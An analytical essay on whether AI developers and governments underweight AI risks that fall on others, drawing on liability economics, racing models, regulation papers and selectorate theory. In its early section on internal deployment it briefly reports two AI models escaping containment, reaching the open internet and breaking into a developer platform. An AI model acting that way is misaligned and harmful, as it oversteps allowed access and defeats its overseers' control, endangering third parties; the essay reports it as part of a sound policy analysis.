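# Do decision-makers who do not bear the costs of AI risks underweight them?

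## Who decides about AI risk and who would bear the harm

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can write, program and carry out research, come from a few companies, usually called frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There are few of them because these systems are expensive to develop. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and on current trends the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Of the notable models released in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. A few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education that reach billions of people. A small number of people therefore make choices that could harm many others, and the question is whether people in that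 position give the harm too little weight.

### The decisions and the people who make them

Developers make three of the four decisions that matter most: whether to train a more capable model, what their own staff may do with it before outsiders have access, and whether to release it. Governments make the fourth, which is what rules apply to training, internal use and release.

An AI model can harm outsiders without being released, a risk that is easy to overlook. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leading companies have in-house systems more capable than anything the public can use. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. In September OpenAI temporarily halted the training of some of its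 most advanced models and decided against releasing one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it judged had not met its own standard for release. "When we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

Inside a company, the chief executive and a few senior managers make decisions about AI risk, a board can overrule or dismiss them, and investors usually elect the board. The balance of power varies between firms, and Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes one case in unusual detail. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven co-founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, leaving 49.9% for everyone who buys ordinary shares. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its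 S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule even the trust. Founders whom shareholders cannot remove can give up profit for safety, but they can also ignore a shareholder who thinks they are reckless.

The United States government has the most direct power over AI developers of any government, since most of them are based there. It has an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and the White House said that they "will aim to" have board committees review their compliance by the end of January. California also has a statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that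 how the state applies it will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### Who is exposed, and what say they have

Decision-makers are accountable when they have to answer to people who can reward, punish or remove them. People whom AI could harm have three ordinary ways to hold decision-makers accountable: refusing to buy, voting and suing.

Users may have all three. Refusing to buy is the most direct because it reduces the developer's revenue, but it does little when every product on the market has the same fault. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of false outputs, which users spend time and money checking. Because nearly all generative systems produce false outputs, even perfect competition would leave users with that burden.

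A citizen who buys nothing from an AI developer can still be harmed by a cyberattack that the developer's model made easier. In a democracy she can vote, but the same vote has to cover every other issue, and it affects AI policy only indirectly. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the backlash in the 2026 US midterm elections. A strong AI bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, or 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives if the president vetoed it.

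A person harmed by AI can also sue, but Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. The claimant has to trace the harm to a particular design choice, while the developer keeps much of the relevant information private. The blame may also lie with the firm that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it, or another user, instead of the developer.

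People in other countries can buy AI products and, in principle, sue abroad, but they have no part in choosing the governments that regulate the developers. Their own governments can restrict what companies sell at home, which does little to protect against an attack launched from elsewhere. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a non-binding call for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

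People not yet born have no say in decisions about AI risk and depend on someone now alive choosing to speak for them. They would inherit the environmental harm that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes and any lasting damage to civilisation. Anthropic's prospectus commits the company to balancing its stockholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". That wording may be broad enough to include future people and foreigners, but it gives them no vote on the board.

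### What 272 experts judged

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked specialists who is exposed to AI risks and who ought to act on them. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's ratings and reasons. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

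The experts rated 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, with each expert rating only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no additional safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

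They also rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 for vulnerability and for responsibility. They rated users and "affected stakeholders" (members of the public and others whom AI affects indirectly) as the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders scored only 2 to 3 for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 to 5. Developers typically scored 3 to 4 for vulnerability, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to lawsuits, lost reputation and regulatory action rather than to the direct harms that fall on the public.

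The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both estimates fell to about 12% with pragmatic mitigations. The risk from competition between developers fell further, from 16.6% to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

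These probabilities need careful interpretation because a $100 billion loss counts as catastrophic, though it is far less severe than human extinction. Forecasting tournaments with much higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with a record of accuracy do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

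The ratings of exposure and responsibility are more reliable, since the experts agreed most about who is highly vulnerable and who bears primary responsibility. But these ratings are opinions, and nobody observed developers making decisions. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that exposure and responsibility are separated in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Airline passengers are exposed to risks for which engineers are responsible, for example, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability hold those responsible to account. The separation therefore does not by itself prove neglect. It becomes a problem where these mechanisms are missing, and Saeri and colleagues judge that for AI they are "nascent or absent".

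### Costs that land on someone else

An external cost is a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the decider, who is not charged for it. If a developer releases a model that makes hacking easier and a hospital loses its records to a hacker who used it, the hospital pays and the developer's finances are unaffected. If a court made the developer compensate the hospital, the external cost would become an ordinary business expense.

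Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a driver with full insurance parks on a less safe street. It may or may not follow from an external cost, which is a loss that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. Saeri and colleagues use "moral hazard" more loosely, for the mismatch between those who are exposed and those who could act. Showing moral hazard in the narrower sense would still require evidence that decision-makers take more risk because of this mismatch.

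Protection from a disaster is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone in a population whether or not they paid for it. A developer that delays a model for more testing bears the whole cost of the delay and may lose customers to a less careful rival, while everyone, including the rival, benefits from the added safety. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave the expense to the others.

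### Three sizes of harm

How far these ideas apply depends on how large the harm is.

Firms can pay for some harms. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). When victims can prove their case, the developer or its insurer pays, so the developer has a financial reason to take care. The obstacles are practical, such as the difficulty of tracing the harm.

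Other harms would cost more than the firm could pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, which would cover a loss at the bottom of the Delphi study's catastrophic range but would come to only $131,000 per death if 1 million people died. Selling the whole company at the $1.5 trillion valuation mentioned in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* would raise $1.5 million per death, and it would sell for far less after causing such a disaster. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. Once the damage exceeds what the firm can pay, further damage does not increase what it can lose in a lawsuit.

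The largest harms would also kill or ruin the people who make decisions about AI risk. Anthropic has warned that its technology could kill up to 8 billion people, which would include its founders. No court would be left to award damages, so liability would not deter decision-makers, but they would be risking their own lives. Whether that makes them careful enough is a separate question from whether financial incentives do, and evidence about oil spills or bank failures may not apply to it.

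### What underweighting means

Decision-makers underweight a harm when they give it less weight than the people exposed to it would if those people bore all the costs and got all the benefits. The definition includes benefits because people who face a danger and gain nothing from it will refuse almost any risk, however small. That would be an unfair standard for a technology that may also cure diseases.

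A decision-maker who seems to underweight a risk because others would bear the harm may instead have misjudged its probability, be more willing to take risks in general, or have knowingly accepted the risk because the benefits seemed larger.

Suppose a company head can release a model now or test it for two more months. Releasing it now is worth $300 million in total, but carries a 1 in 50 chance of an accident that the tests would have prevented. The accident would do $10 billion of damage, so the average loss is $200 million. The people exposed are cautious, like people who buy insurance, and accept a risk only if the gain is at least twice the average loss. If all the gains and losses were theirs, they would want at least $400 million, so they would wait. The company head releases the model now, and any of four explanations would account for her decision.

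| Explanation | Damage she counts | Chance she believes | Value she sees in releasing now | Gain she requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweighting | $1 billion, the part she expects courts to make the company pay | 1 in 50 | $300 million | Twice the average loss |
| Misjudged probability | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $300 million | Twice the average loss |
| More willing to take risks | $10 billion | 1 in 50 | $300 million | Anything above the average loss |
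| Larger benefits | $10 billion | 1 in 50 | $2 billion, because she expects medical advances | Twice the average loss |

Making her pay the whole $10 billion herself, with everything else unchanged, would distinguish underweighting from the other three cases. She would now wait if she had been underweighting the harm, but in the other cases she would still release, because she was already counting the full damage. A risky release alone does not show which case applies, so the most useful evidence comes from situations where a different person pays and little else changes.

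In practice the explanations can overlap, because the same incentives can also lead decision-makers to misjudge the probability of harm. A company that will not pay for a harm has less reason to fund research into how likely it is, and a company head who profits from a release may find it easier to believe the 1 in 1,000 estimate.

### Four positions

One economic argument is that developers underweight AI risks because they keep the gains from going ahead, pay for only part of the damage, and lose ground to rivals if they slow down. A political argument is that governments also underweight these risks when leaders can stay in power by rewarding a small circle of supporters (the winning coalition) instead of protecting everyone. An objection to both is that decision-makers share the danger, so they have as much to lose as anyone from the worst harms and good reason to be careful. A fourth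 argument is that more accountability would not help, because voters, customers and shareholders may be no better informed or more patient than the people they would hold to account.

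## The case that developers underweight harm to others

A company deciding how much to spend on safety compares the cost of a precaution with the losses it would save the company. Harm to others does not enter that comparison unless someone makes the company pay for it. Customers can do that by paying less for a dangerous product, courts by awarding damages, and governments by imposing fines or safety rules. If these together cost the company less than the full harm, it will spend less on safety than the people exposed would want, even if it is neither malicious nor wrong about the risks.

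The same reasoning explains why factories pollute. Applying it to AI developers requires two assumptions, either of which could be false. The first is that customers, courts and regulators do not penalize developers for much of the harm they cause. The second is that the people who run these companies consider only their own gains and losses.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A court cannot collect more than the defendant has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this limit changes behaviour before any accident. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage treats the possible damage as only $30,000, because that is the most he can lose. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

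In the model, x is what the company spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, H is the harm an accident would do, and A is the company's assets. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society wants the lowest total of spending and average harm:

x + p(x) · H

The company never pays more than its assets in damages, so it minimises a different total, which Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes out in slightly different notation:

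x + p(x) · min(H, A)

Here min(H, A) means the smaller of H and A. Society is best off if the company spends on care until another dollar reduces expected harm by only a dollar, but the company stops when another dollar reduces its expected payout by only a dollar. If its assets are a tenth of the harm, the last dollar it spends must lower the probability of harm ten times as much as if it were liable for the full harm and could pay, so it stops sooner.

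Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $2 billion on safeguards that would cut the probability of a disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The disaster would do $1 trillion of harm.

| Who is counting | Loss if the disaster happens | Average loss without safeguards | Average loss with safeguards | Benefit of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
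| The company | $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| The company, if it expects courts to hold it liable only half the time | $50 billion on average | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |

The safeguards' benefit to society is four times their cost, but buying them would leave the company $1.2 billion worse off on average, or $1.6 billion if it expected to escape liability half the time.

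The limit also affects whether the company starts the project at all. Say the project would earn $3 billion and benefit nobody else. It should not go ahead even with the safeguards, because they would cost $2 billion and leave $2 billion of expected harm, which together is more than the project would earn. The company would go ahead without the safeguards, expecting to pay $1 billion in damages and make a profit of $2 billion. If a regulator forced it to buy the safeguards, it would still go ahead, because it would expect to make $0.8 billion. Shavell notes that safety regulation has this weakness because a company that follows the rules does not pay for the harm that remains.

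These figures assume strict liability, under which a company owes damages for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it owes damages only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that the shortfall in care is smaller under negligence, because taking proper care removes the company's liability altogether instead of only making a payout less likely. In the example, a company would buy the safeguards if it had $200 billion at stake under negligence, compared with $250 billion under strict liability. But to apply a negligence rule, a court has to know what proper care would have been, which is hard for a technology this new.

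Insurance could make up the difference, but the company has little reason to buy it. A premium that matched the average harm would be $10 billion, while going without insurance costs the company only $1 billion in average damages. If the law required full insurance, the result would depend on whether the insurer could check the company's safeguards. If it could, it would charge a company with safeguards $2 billion instead of $10 billion, and the company would buy them to save the $8 billion. If it could not, it would charge the same either way, and the company would have no financial reason to take care. The public might then be worse off than if the company had no insurance and at least stood to lose its own assets.

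A developer may have more to lose than a court could collect. The prospect of losing Anthropic's $131 billion in funds would not be enough to make the safeguards worthwhile in this example. But a disaster that destroyed the company would also cost its owners the $1.5 trillion at which investors value it, even if victims received none of that money. Owners who expected to lose all of it would pay for the safeguards. The judgment-proof argument is therefore weak when the company is very valuable and everyone would trace the disaster to it. It is much stronger for harms of many trillions of dollars, or for harms whose origin nobody can prove. Field evidence is needed to determine whether real companies with little to lose take less care, because the model cannot show this.

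### Why ordinary incentives may be weaker for AI

Companies in many industries could save money by neglecting safety and mostly do not, so the argument needs a reason to expect AI developers to be different. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives several. In an ordinary market, buyers pay more for a product they know to be safe, and a company that sells dangerous products loses its reputation. But few buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI system, just as few airline passengers could judge aviation software. They could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor plan if a single failure might be catastrophic.

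Developers may not know how safe their systems are, because nobody fully understands how these systems reach their decisions or can test every possible input. A developer that is overconfident about its system will spend too little on safety even by its own standards, but because it has misjudged the probability of harm, not because it underweights harm to others.

Even well-informed buyers would mainly protect themselves. Faulty brakes endanger the driver as well as pedestrians, so a car buyer has a reason to avoid them. With AI, the buyer may face no danger. If a court system buys biased software to predict which defendants will reoffend, the harm falls on the defendants rather than the court system. Other harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, come from many companies at once, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

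The second *International AI Safety Report* explains why suing a developer is also difficult. Economists would call the result a market failure, because the price of an AI product leaves out part of the harm it does to other people.

Regulators could supply the missing incentive, but they would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition. A developer may want to prevent governments from using its software to suppress political speech, but the safeguards may cost more than they would earn or save the company. Microsoft responded to this problem by asking for regulation requiring companies to invest in such safeguards.

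This argument is based on how product markets work, and Askell and colleagues did not measure what any developer spends on safety. Part of it is also out of date, because they saw little regulation aimed at AI in 2019, before California passed its transparency statute and the European Union passed its AI Act. But buyers still have difficulty judging safety, and the victims still have no part in the sale.

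### What competition adds

A developer with no rivals would invest in safety up to the point that customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile. Competition gives developers a reason to invest less, because they lose ground to rivals while they test. Askell and colleagues describe how this can turn into a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts its testing to get ahead, the others cut theirs to keep up, and they all finish in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous systems. The pressure is greatest in a preemption race, where the first to act takes most of the prize, so each side has a reason to act before it is ready.

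*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first AI, which is assumed to be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team could gain by changing its own choice alone, the danger of disaster can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning. More surprisingly, the danger also rises with how much the teams know about each other.

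An example much simpler than their model shows how these results can arise. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 points to a team, and both a disaster and a rival's victory are worth nothing. A team can cut safety to go faster, but if it then wins, there is a 10% chance of disaster.

- Two teams do not know who is ahead, and cutting safety would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Its average score would fall from 50 points to 49.5, so it stays careful.
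- Five teams do not know who is ahead, and the same cut would raise a team's chance from 20% to 25%. Its average score would rise from 20 points to 22.5, so it cuts.
- Two teams know that they are exactly level, so a team that cuts safety alone is certain to win. Its average score would rise from 50 points to 90, so it cuts. The other team does the same, and both end up with 45 points, which is worse than if they had both stayed careful.

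Enmity matters because it determines how bad it is to lose. If the two level teams each valued a rival's safe win at 90 points instead of nothing, a team would average 95 points by staying careful and 90 by cutting safety, so the race would stop. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information makes the race more dangerous overall, although a team that knew it was far ahead could slow down and still expect to win.

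A disaster in this example wipes out everything the winner hoped to gain, so the teams are not shifting risk onto others as a judgment-proof company does. They still give the harm less weight than the public would, because the public would get a powerful AI whichever team won and would not accept a 10% chance of disaster to change which team wins.

How well this describes the AI industry depends on how much companies gain from being first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may be small. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. AI development may also be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final winner. A moderate advantage from being first would still create pressure to hurry, but a company that expected to compete for decades would have more reason to protect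 its reputation.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which have made selling unsafe drugs expensive. Competition therefore worsens an existing gap between a company's incentives and the public interest, and does much less damage where that gap is small.

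### Why charging for damage may not be enough

If the problem is that developers do not pay for the harm they cause, the obvious remedy is to make them pay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models when this would work. In the model, a single developer sells an AI system to some or all of a population over two periods. Each additional user slightly harms every household, and the developer suffers at most as much as one household. The developer can release the system to everyone immediately, or test it on a limited group first and then decide whether to release it to everyone.

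Suppose there are one million households, and each user pays a developer $100 and does an average of $0.0002 of harm to every household. The harm adds up to $200 per user, so society loses $100 on each sale. The developer receives $100 and suffers only $0.0002 of the harm, so it sells to everyone.

Now suppose the government charges the developer for all the damage after it happens. A developer that also expects $200 of harm per user would expect to lose money, so it would keep the system off the market. In the model, this charge fully corrects the developer's incentives only if the developer and society agree about the risk. A more optimistic developer might expect $50 of harm per user, and therefore a $50 profit on each sale. It would release the system, and the government could collect only after the harm was done.

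The government could instead charge $200 per user in advance, using its own estimate. That would stop the full release, but an optimistic developer would still want to test on more people than society would choose, because it expects good results and a profitable release afterwards. A charge could correct this if the government knew how optimistic the developer was, but the developer would pay less by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is.

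Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control the decision directly by setting the maximum size of the test, reviewing the results, and then approving the system or ordering its withdrawal. In their model, this works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. It also works under limited liability, which they model as a cap on what the developer pays in each period, equal to its sales revenue. Charging for realised damage fails under that cap even if everyone agrees about the risk, for the same reason as in Shavell's model.

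The cap on payments leads developers to underweight harm, because they ignore damage they will never pay for. Optimism leads them to misjudge the probability of harm, and would do so even if they had to pay for all the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues assume, without testing it, that developers are more optimistic than society. They also measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which treats those beliefs as correct. They accept that charging developers for damage works well if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, disagreement is limited, and courts can enforce the charge.

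Another assumption that makes developers look worse is that the developer in the model is a monopolist. It charges users the most they are willing to pay, so it captures all the benefit they expect. Real developers compete, and their customers often get more from a product than they pay for it. A company that ignores harm to others may also ignore benefits to others, which would make it release too little. This matters more for the decision whether to release an AI model than for precautions such as security checks, which reduce the harm without taking much away from users.

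The policy conclusion has also changed between versions of the paper. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that combining compulsory testing with liability produces the best outcome when testing is cheap, even if liability is limited. The models consistently show that a developer left to itself releases too readily, but they are less reliable on which remedy is best.

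### If leaders care about other people

The argument's weakest premise is that companies count only their own gains and losses. Askell and colleagues adopt it to analyse a kind of worst case, but they do not find it plausible. Companies consist of people, and many of them, as technology workers have shown, care how their products affect others. Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit may help make them that way.

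Modest concern for others can be enough to make a leader take precautions that cost much less than the harm they prevent. In the earlier example, the $2 billion of safeguards would prevent $8 billion of average harm, of which the company would have paid $0.8 billion and other people $7.2 billion. The safeguards would therefore cost the company $1.2 billion on balance. A leader who cared about nobody else would decline to buy them, but one who valued a dollar of other people's losses at 17 cents or more would buy them, because 17% of $7.2 billion is just over $1.2 billion.

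Leaders have to care more about other people to take expensive precautions. If the same safeguards cost $5 billion, they would still be a bargain for society, but the leader would have to value other people's losses at 58 cents on the dollar or more to justify buying them. Partial altruism therefore reduces the neglect of precautions but doesn't eliminate it, and the precautions that companies still neglect will be the expensive ones, such as delaying a system for several months or not building it at all.

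Altruists weigh benefits to others as well as harms. A leader who cares about strangers and expects AI to cure diseases will think every month of delay harms people, and may accept more danger than a selfish leader who worries about lawsuits. She is not underweighting the harm if she is right about the cures, since the people exposed to it would want them too. But her altruism makes the decision worse if she has talked herself into expecting cures because she wants to release the model.

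Competition limits what a well-meaning leader can do alone. If she slows down, a less careful rival may develop the technology first, and the public may be no safer. She might even release a system she thinks the world would be better without, because she expects the rival's to be worse. She may sincerely believe this, but every company in the race can believe the same about the others, and a company that only wants profits can give the same explanation.

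Yet altruism makes agreement easier. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer risks closer to the level that is best for society, which would make the race a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to lose by cooperating alone. They expect cooperation to be more likely when companies trust one another, share large gains from caution and large losses from a race, lose little by being careful alone, and gain little by not cooperating when others do. A partly altruistic company might welcome a safety rule that reduced its profits, provided the rule also bound its rivals, whereas a selfish company would welcome a rule only if it expected to profit from it.

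## The case that governments protect only those they depend on

A government can impose the same safety rule on every company in its territory, which even a well-meaning developer cannot do alone. Whether it does depends on its leader, who wants to stay in office and has other uses for the money and political effort. The political argument is that a leader who depends on only a few people to stay in office will reward them instead of protecting everyone.

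The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed this idea into selectorate theory, which they set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their aim was to explain corruption, poverty and war, so applying the theory to AI requires extra inferences, some of which are doubtful.

### Whom a leader has to please

The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some formal part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group within it whose backing keeps her in power. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, give the example of England in 1199, when 197 barons and the pope chose a successor to Richard I. In the United States the selectorate is the electorate. Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was the 43% or so who voted for him, or strictly, just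 enough of them to beat George Bush's 38%. A country can have a very large S and a tiny W. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but he needed only the Republican Guard and his own clan to stay in power.

The leader spends her revenue partly on public goods and partly on private benefits, which only her supporters receive. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) count national security and the rule of law as public goods, and patronage, bribes and state-granted monopolies as private benefits. Most real policies combine the two. Weapons may protect the whole country, but the contract to build them is a private benefit if the government gives it to a friend without asking for other bids.

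### How the size of the coalition changes what a leader buys

Suppose a safety measure costs 20 units of money and gives each citizen an expected benefit worth 0.1 units. The leader could instead divide the 20 units equally among the W members of her coalition, giving each 20/W. Her supporters prefer whichever option gives them more.

| Coalition size (W) | Private benefit per supporter | Safety benefit per supporter | What the leader buys |
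|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Private benefits |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Either |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Safety |

The leader switches to safety once she needs more than 200 supporters, because private benefits then become too expensive. She has to pay for each supporter separately, while the safety measure costs 20 however many people it protects.

If the country has 10,000 citizens, the measure is worth 1,000 in total, or 50 times its cost. A leader with 50 supporters counts only the 5 units of benefit that reach them, so she rejects it. A leader with 1,000 supporters counts 100, so she would accept this measure but still reject one that cost 150 and did the same good, even though the country would gain far more than it paid. A larger coalition therefore reduces underweighting but doesn't end it unless the coalition includes everybody.

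In the full model, leaders buy some of each. Let x be the amount of the public good, p its price, and g the private benefit that each supporter receives. The leader's total spending, which cannot exceed her revenue R, is

p · x + W · g

Another unit of the public good costs p. Another unit of private benefit for every supporter costs W. She gets the most support for her money when the last dollar spent on either one is worth the same to a supporter:

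(value of one more unit of x) / p = (value of one more unit of g) / W

If the winning coalition (W) doubles in size, private benefits cost the leader twice as much but public goods cost the same, so she shifts money to public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that as W grows, she has to spend more in total and keeps less for herself.

### Why supporters stay with a leader who performs badly

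A challenger can promise to spend the whole budget on whoever helps him into office. Supporters hesitate because he may later replace them with people he likes better. In the model, a defector's chance of keeping a place in the new leader's coalition is W/S, where W is the number of supporters a leader needs and S is the number of people he can choose them from. If he needs 10 supporters and can choose from 1,000 people, the chance is 1 in 100.

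A simplified version of the model shows how much this is worth to the leader in power. Say she has $1,000 a year, needs 10 supporters, and gives out only private benefits. Her supporters value each year's money half as much as the previous year's, so a steady yearly payment is worth twice its amount today. The challenger offers each of them $100 in his first year. After that, he would pay what she pays now, but only to the supporters he kept.

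- If the selectorate has 20 members, a defector has an even chance of being kept. The leader has to pay each supporter about $67 a year to match the challenger's offer, and she has $333 left over.
- If the selectorate has 1,000 members, a defector will almost certainly lose everything after the first year. The leader can hold her supporters with about $50 each and has nearly $500 left over.

In the larger selectorate, the leader can steal or waste half the budget and survive. Her coalition's loyalty also protects her if she governs badly in other ways, such as by ignoring a danger to the public. A large electorate therefore does not make a leader careful if her coalition stays small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect the most neglect in autocracies that hold rigged elections with universal suffrage.

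Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that "patience is not a virtue", because in this model supporters who care more about the future get less from their leader. They have more to fear from losing their place, so she can keep their support with less money. If the supporters in the second case valued next year's money at 90% of this year's, she would need to give them only about $10 each.

### A ruler who owns part of the damage

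In selectorate theory, a leader can spend the money she keeps however she likes, and she may have a selfish reason to spend some of it on protecting the country. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but used his army to suppress other bandits. Most people there seem to have preferred him to the bandits, who robbed them and moved on. Feng lost tax revenue whenever someone else plundered his subjects, so keeping order protected his income.

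Olson calls this an encompassing interest. The larger the share of a society's income a ruler receives, the more reason he has to protect all of it. If he takes a third of any extra income in tax, he will keep spending on public goods until the last dollar spent adds only three dollars to national income, one of which goes to him. He stops there because he would get back less than he spent, even though the country would still gain from further spending.

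McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, gives the share as a formula. Call it E, although McGuire writes S, which here stands for the selectorate:

E = F + (1 − F) · t

An autocrat who has no other income and sets a tax rate of one third receives one third of national income. A majority that earns three fifths of national income and takes half of what everyone else earns receives four fifths. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a majority with a large enough share of market income will stop redistributing to itself altogether and provide the ideal level of public goods.

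If a disaster would destroy $100 billion of output, a precaution that lowers its probability by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to the country. The autocrat would pay up to $333 million for it and the majority up to $800 million. Olson notes that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so its members would pay less than $10 million.

An autocrat who counts a third of the damage is much more careful than the leader with 50 supporters, who counts 0.5% of the benefit. The difference arises mostly because McGuire and Olson assume the autocrat has no challenger, while a leader in selectorate theory loses office if she spends on the public what her supporters expected for themselves. The encompassing interest therefore matters most for secure rulers. It also covers only what a ruler can tax. Selfishness alone would give him little reason to prevent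 the deaths of people who produced nothing he could take, and even less to protect anyone's privacy.

### What a leader can gain from AI

A leader cannot reserve the benefit of a safety rule for her supporters. The idea that AI safety is a public good is now common, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) is devoted to it.

A political leader can reserve many of the gains from being ahead in AI for her supporters, because governments can hand out defence contracts, permission to build data centres, cheap electricity and licences to export chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe an older example from African farming, in which some governments bought all crops at low prices and then gave cheap loans, seed and fertiliser to farmers they favoured. A leader could do something similar with AI by passing a strict rule and exempting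 her friends. Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes current American policy as erratic, with licensing by executive fiat. He does not accuse officials of selling favours, but permission that depends on one person's decision is easy to use as a reward.

A government can also protect only a few groups from cyberattacks. It might give its best defensive software to favoured banks and leave small hospitals to manage for themselves. It could not be this selective about a disaster that would kill everyone.

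Safety rules differ from the measures in the model because developers, not the government, pay most of the cost. A leader therefore risks little political support by imposing a rule unless she depends on developers. On this reasoning, a leader with a small coalition might regulate AI strictly if the people who profit from AI were outside her coalition or if she feared that a rival could use it against her.

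A large coalition does not guarantee caution either. National security and cures for diseases are public goods, as safety is. An elected leader may speed up AI development because she thinks her supporters will gain more from security and cures than from safety. If she is right, she is not underweighting the harm to them.

### The United States and China

An American president needs tens of millions of supporters. Dividing $20 billion in private benefits among 40 million supporters would give each of them $500. The president should prefer to spend the money on AI safety if that would be worth more than $500 to each supporter. Under selectorate theory alone, American leaders therefore have a fairly strong reason to protect the public, and any neglect of AI risk would need a further explanation.

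The coalition a government depends on may be smaller than the electorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point to India, where in many constituencies a local patron can deliver a block of votes, so politicians have to satisfy the patrons instead of the voters. Something similar could happen on a subject that few voters follow, if donors and companies follow it closely and everyone else votes on other grounds. This goes beyond the theory, which assumes a single coalition for all policies.

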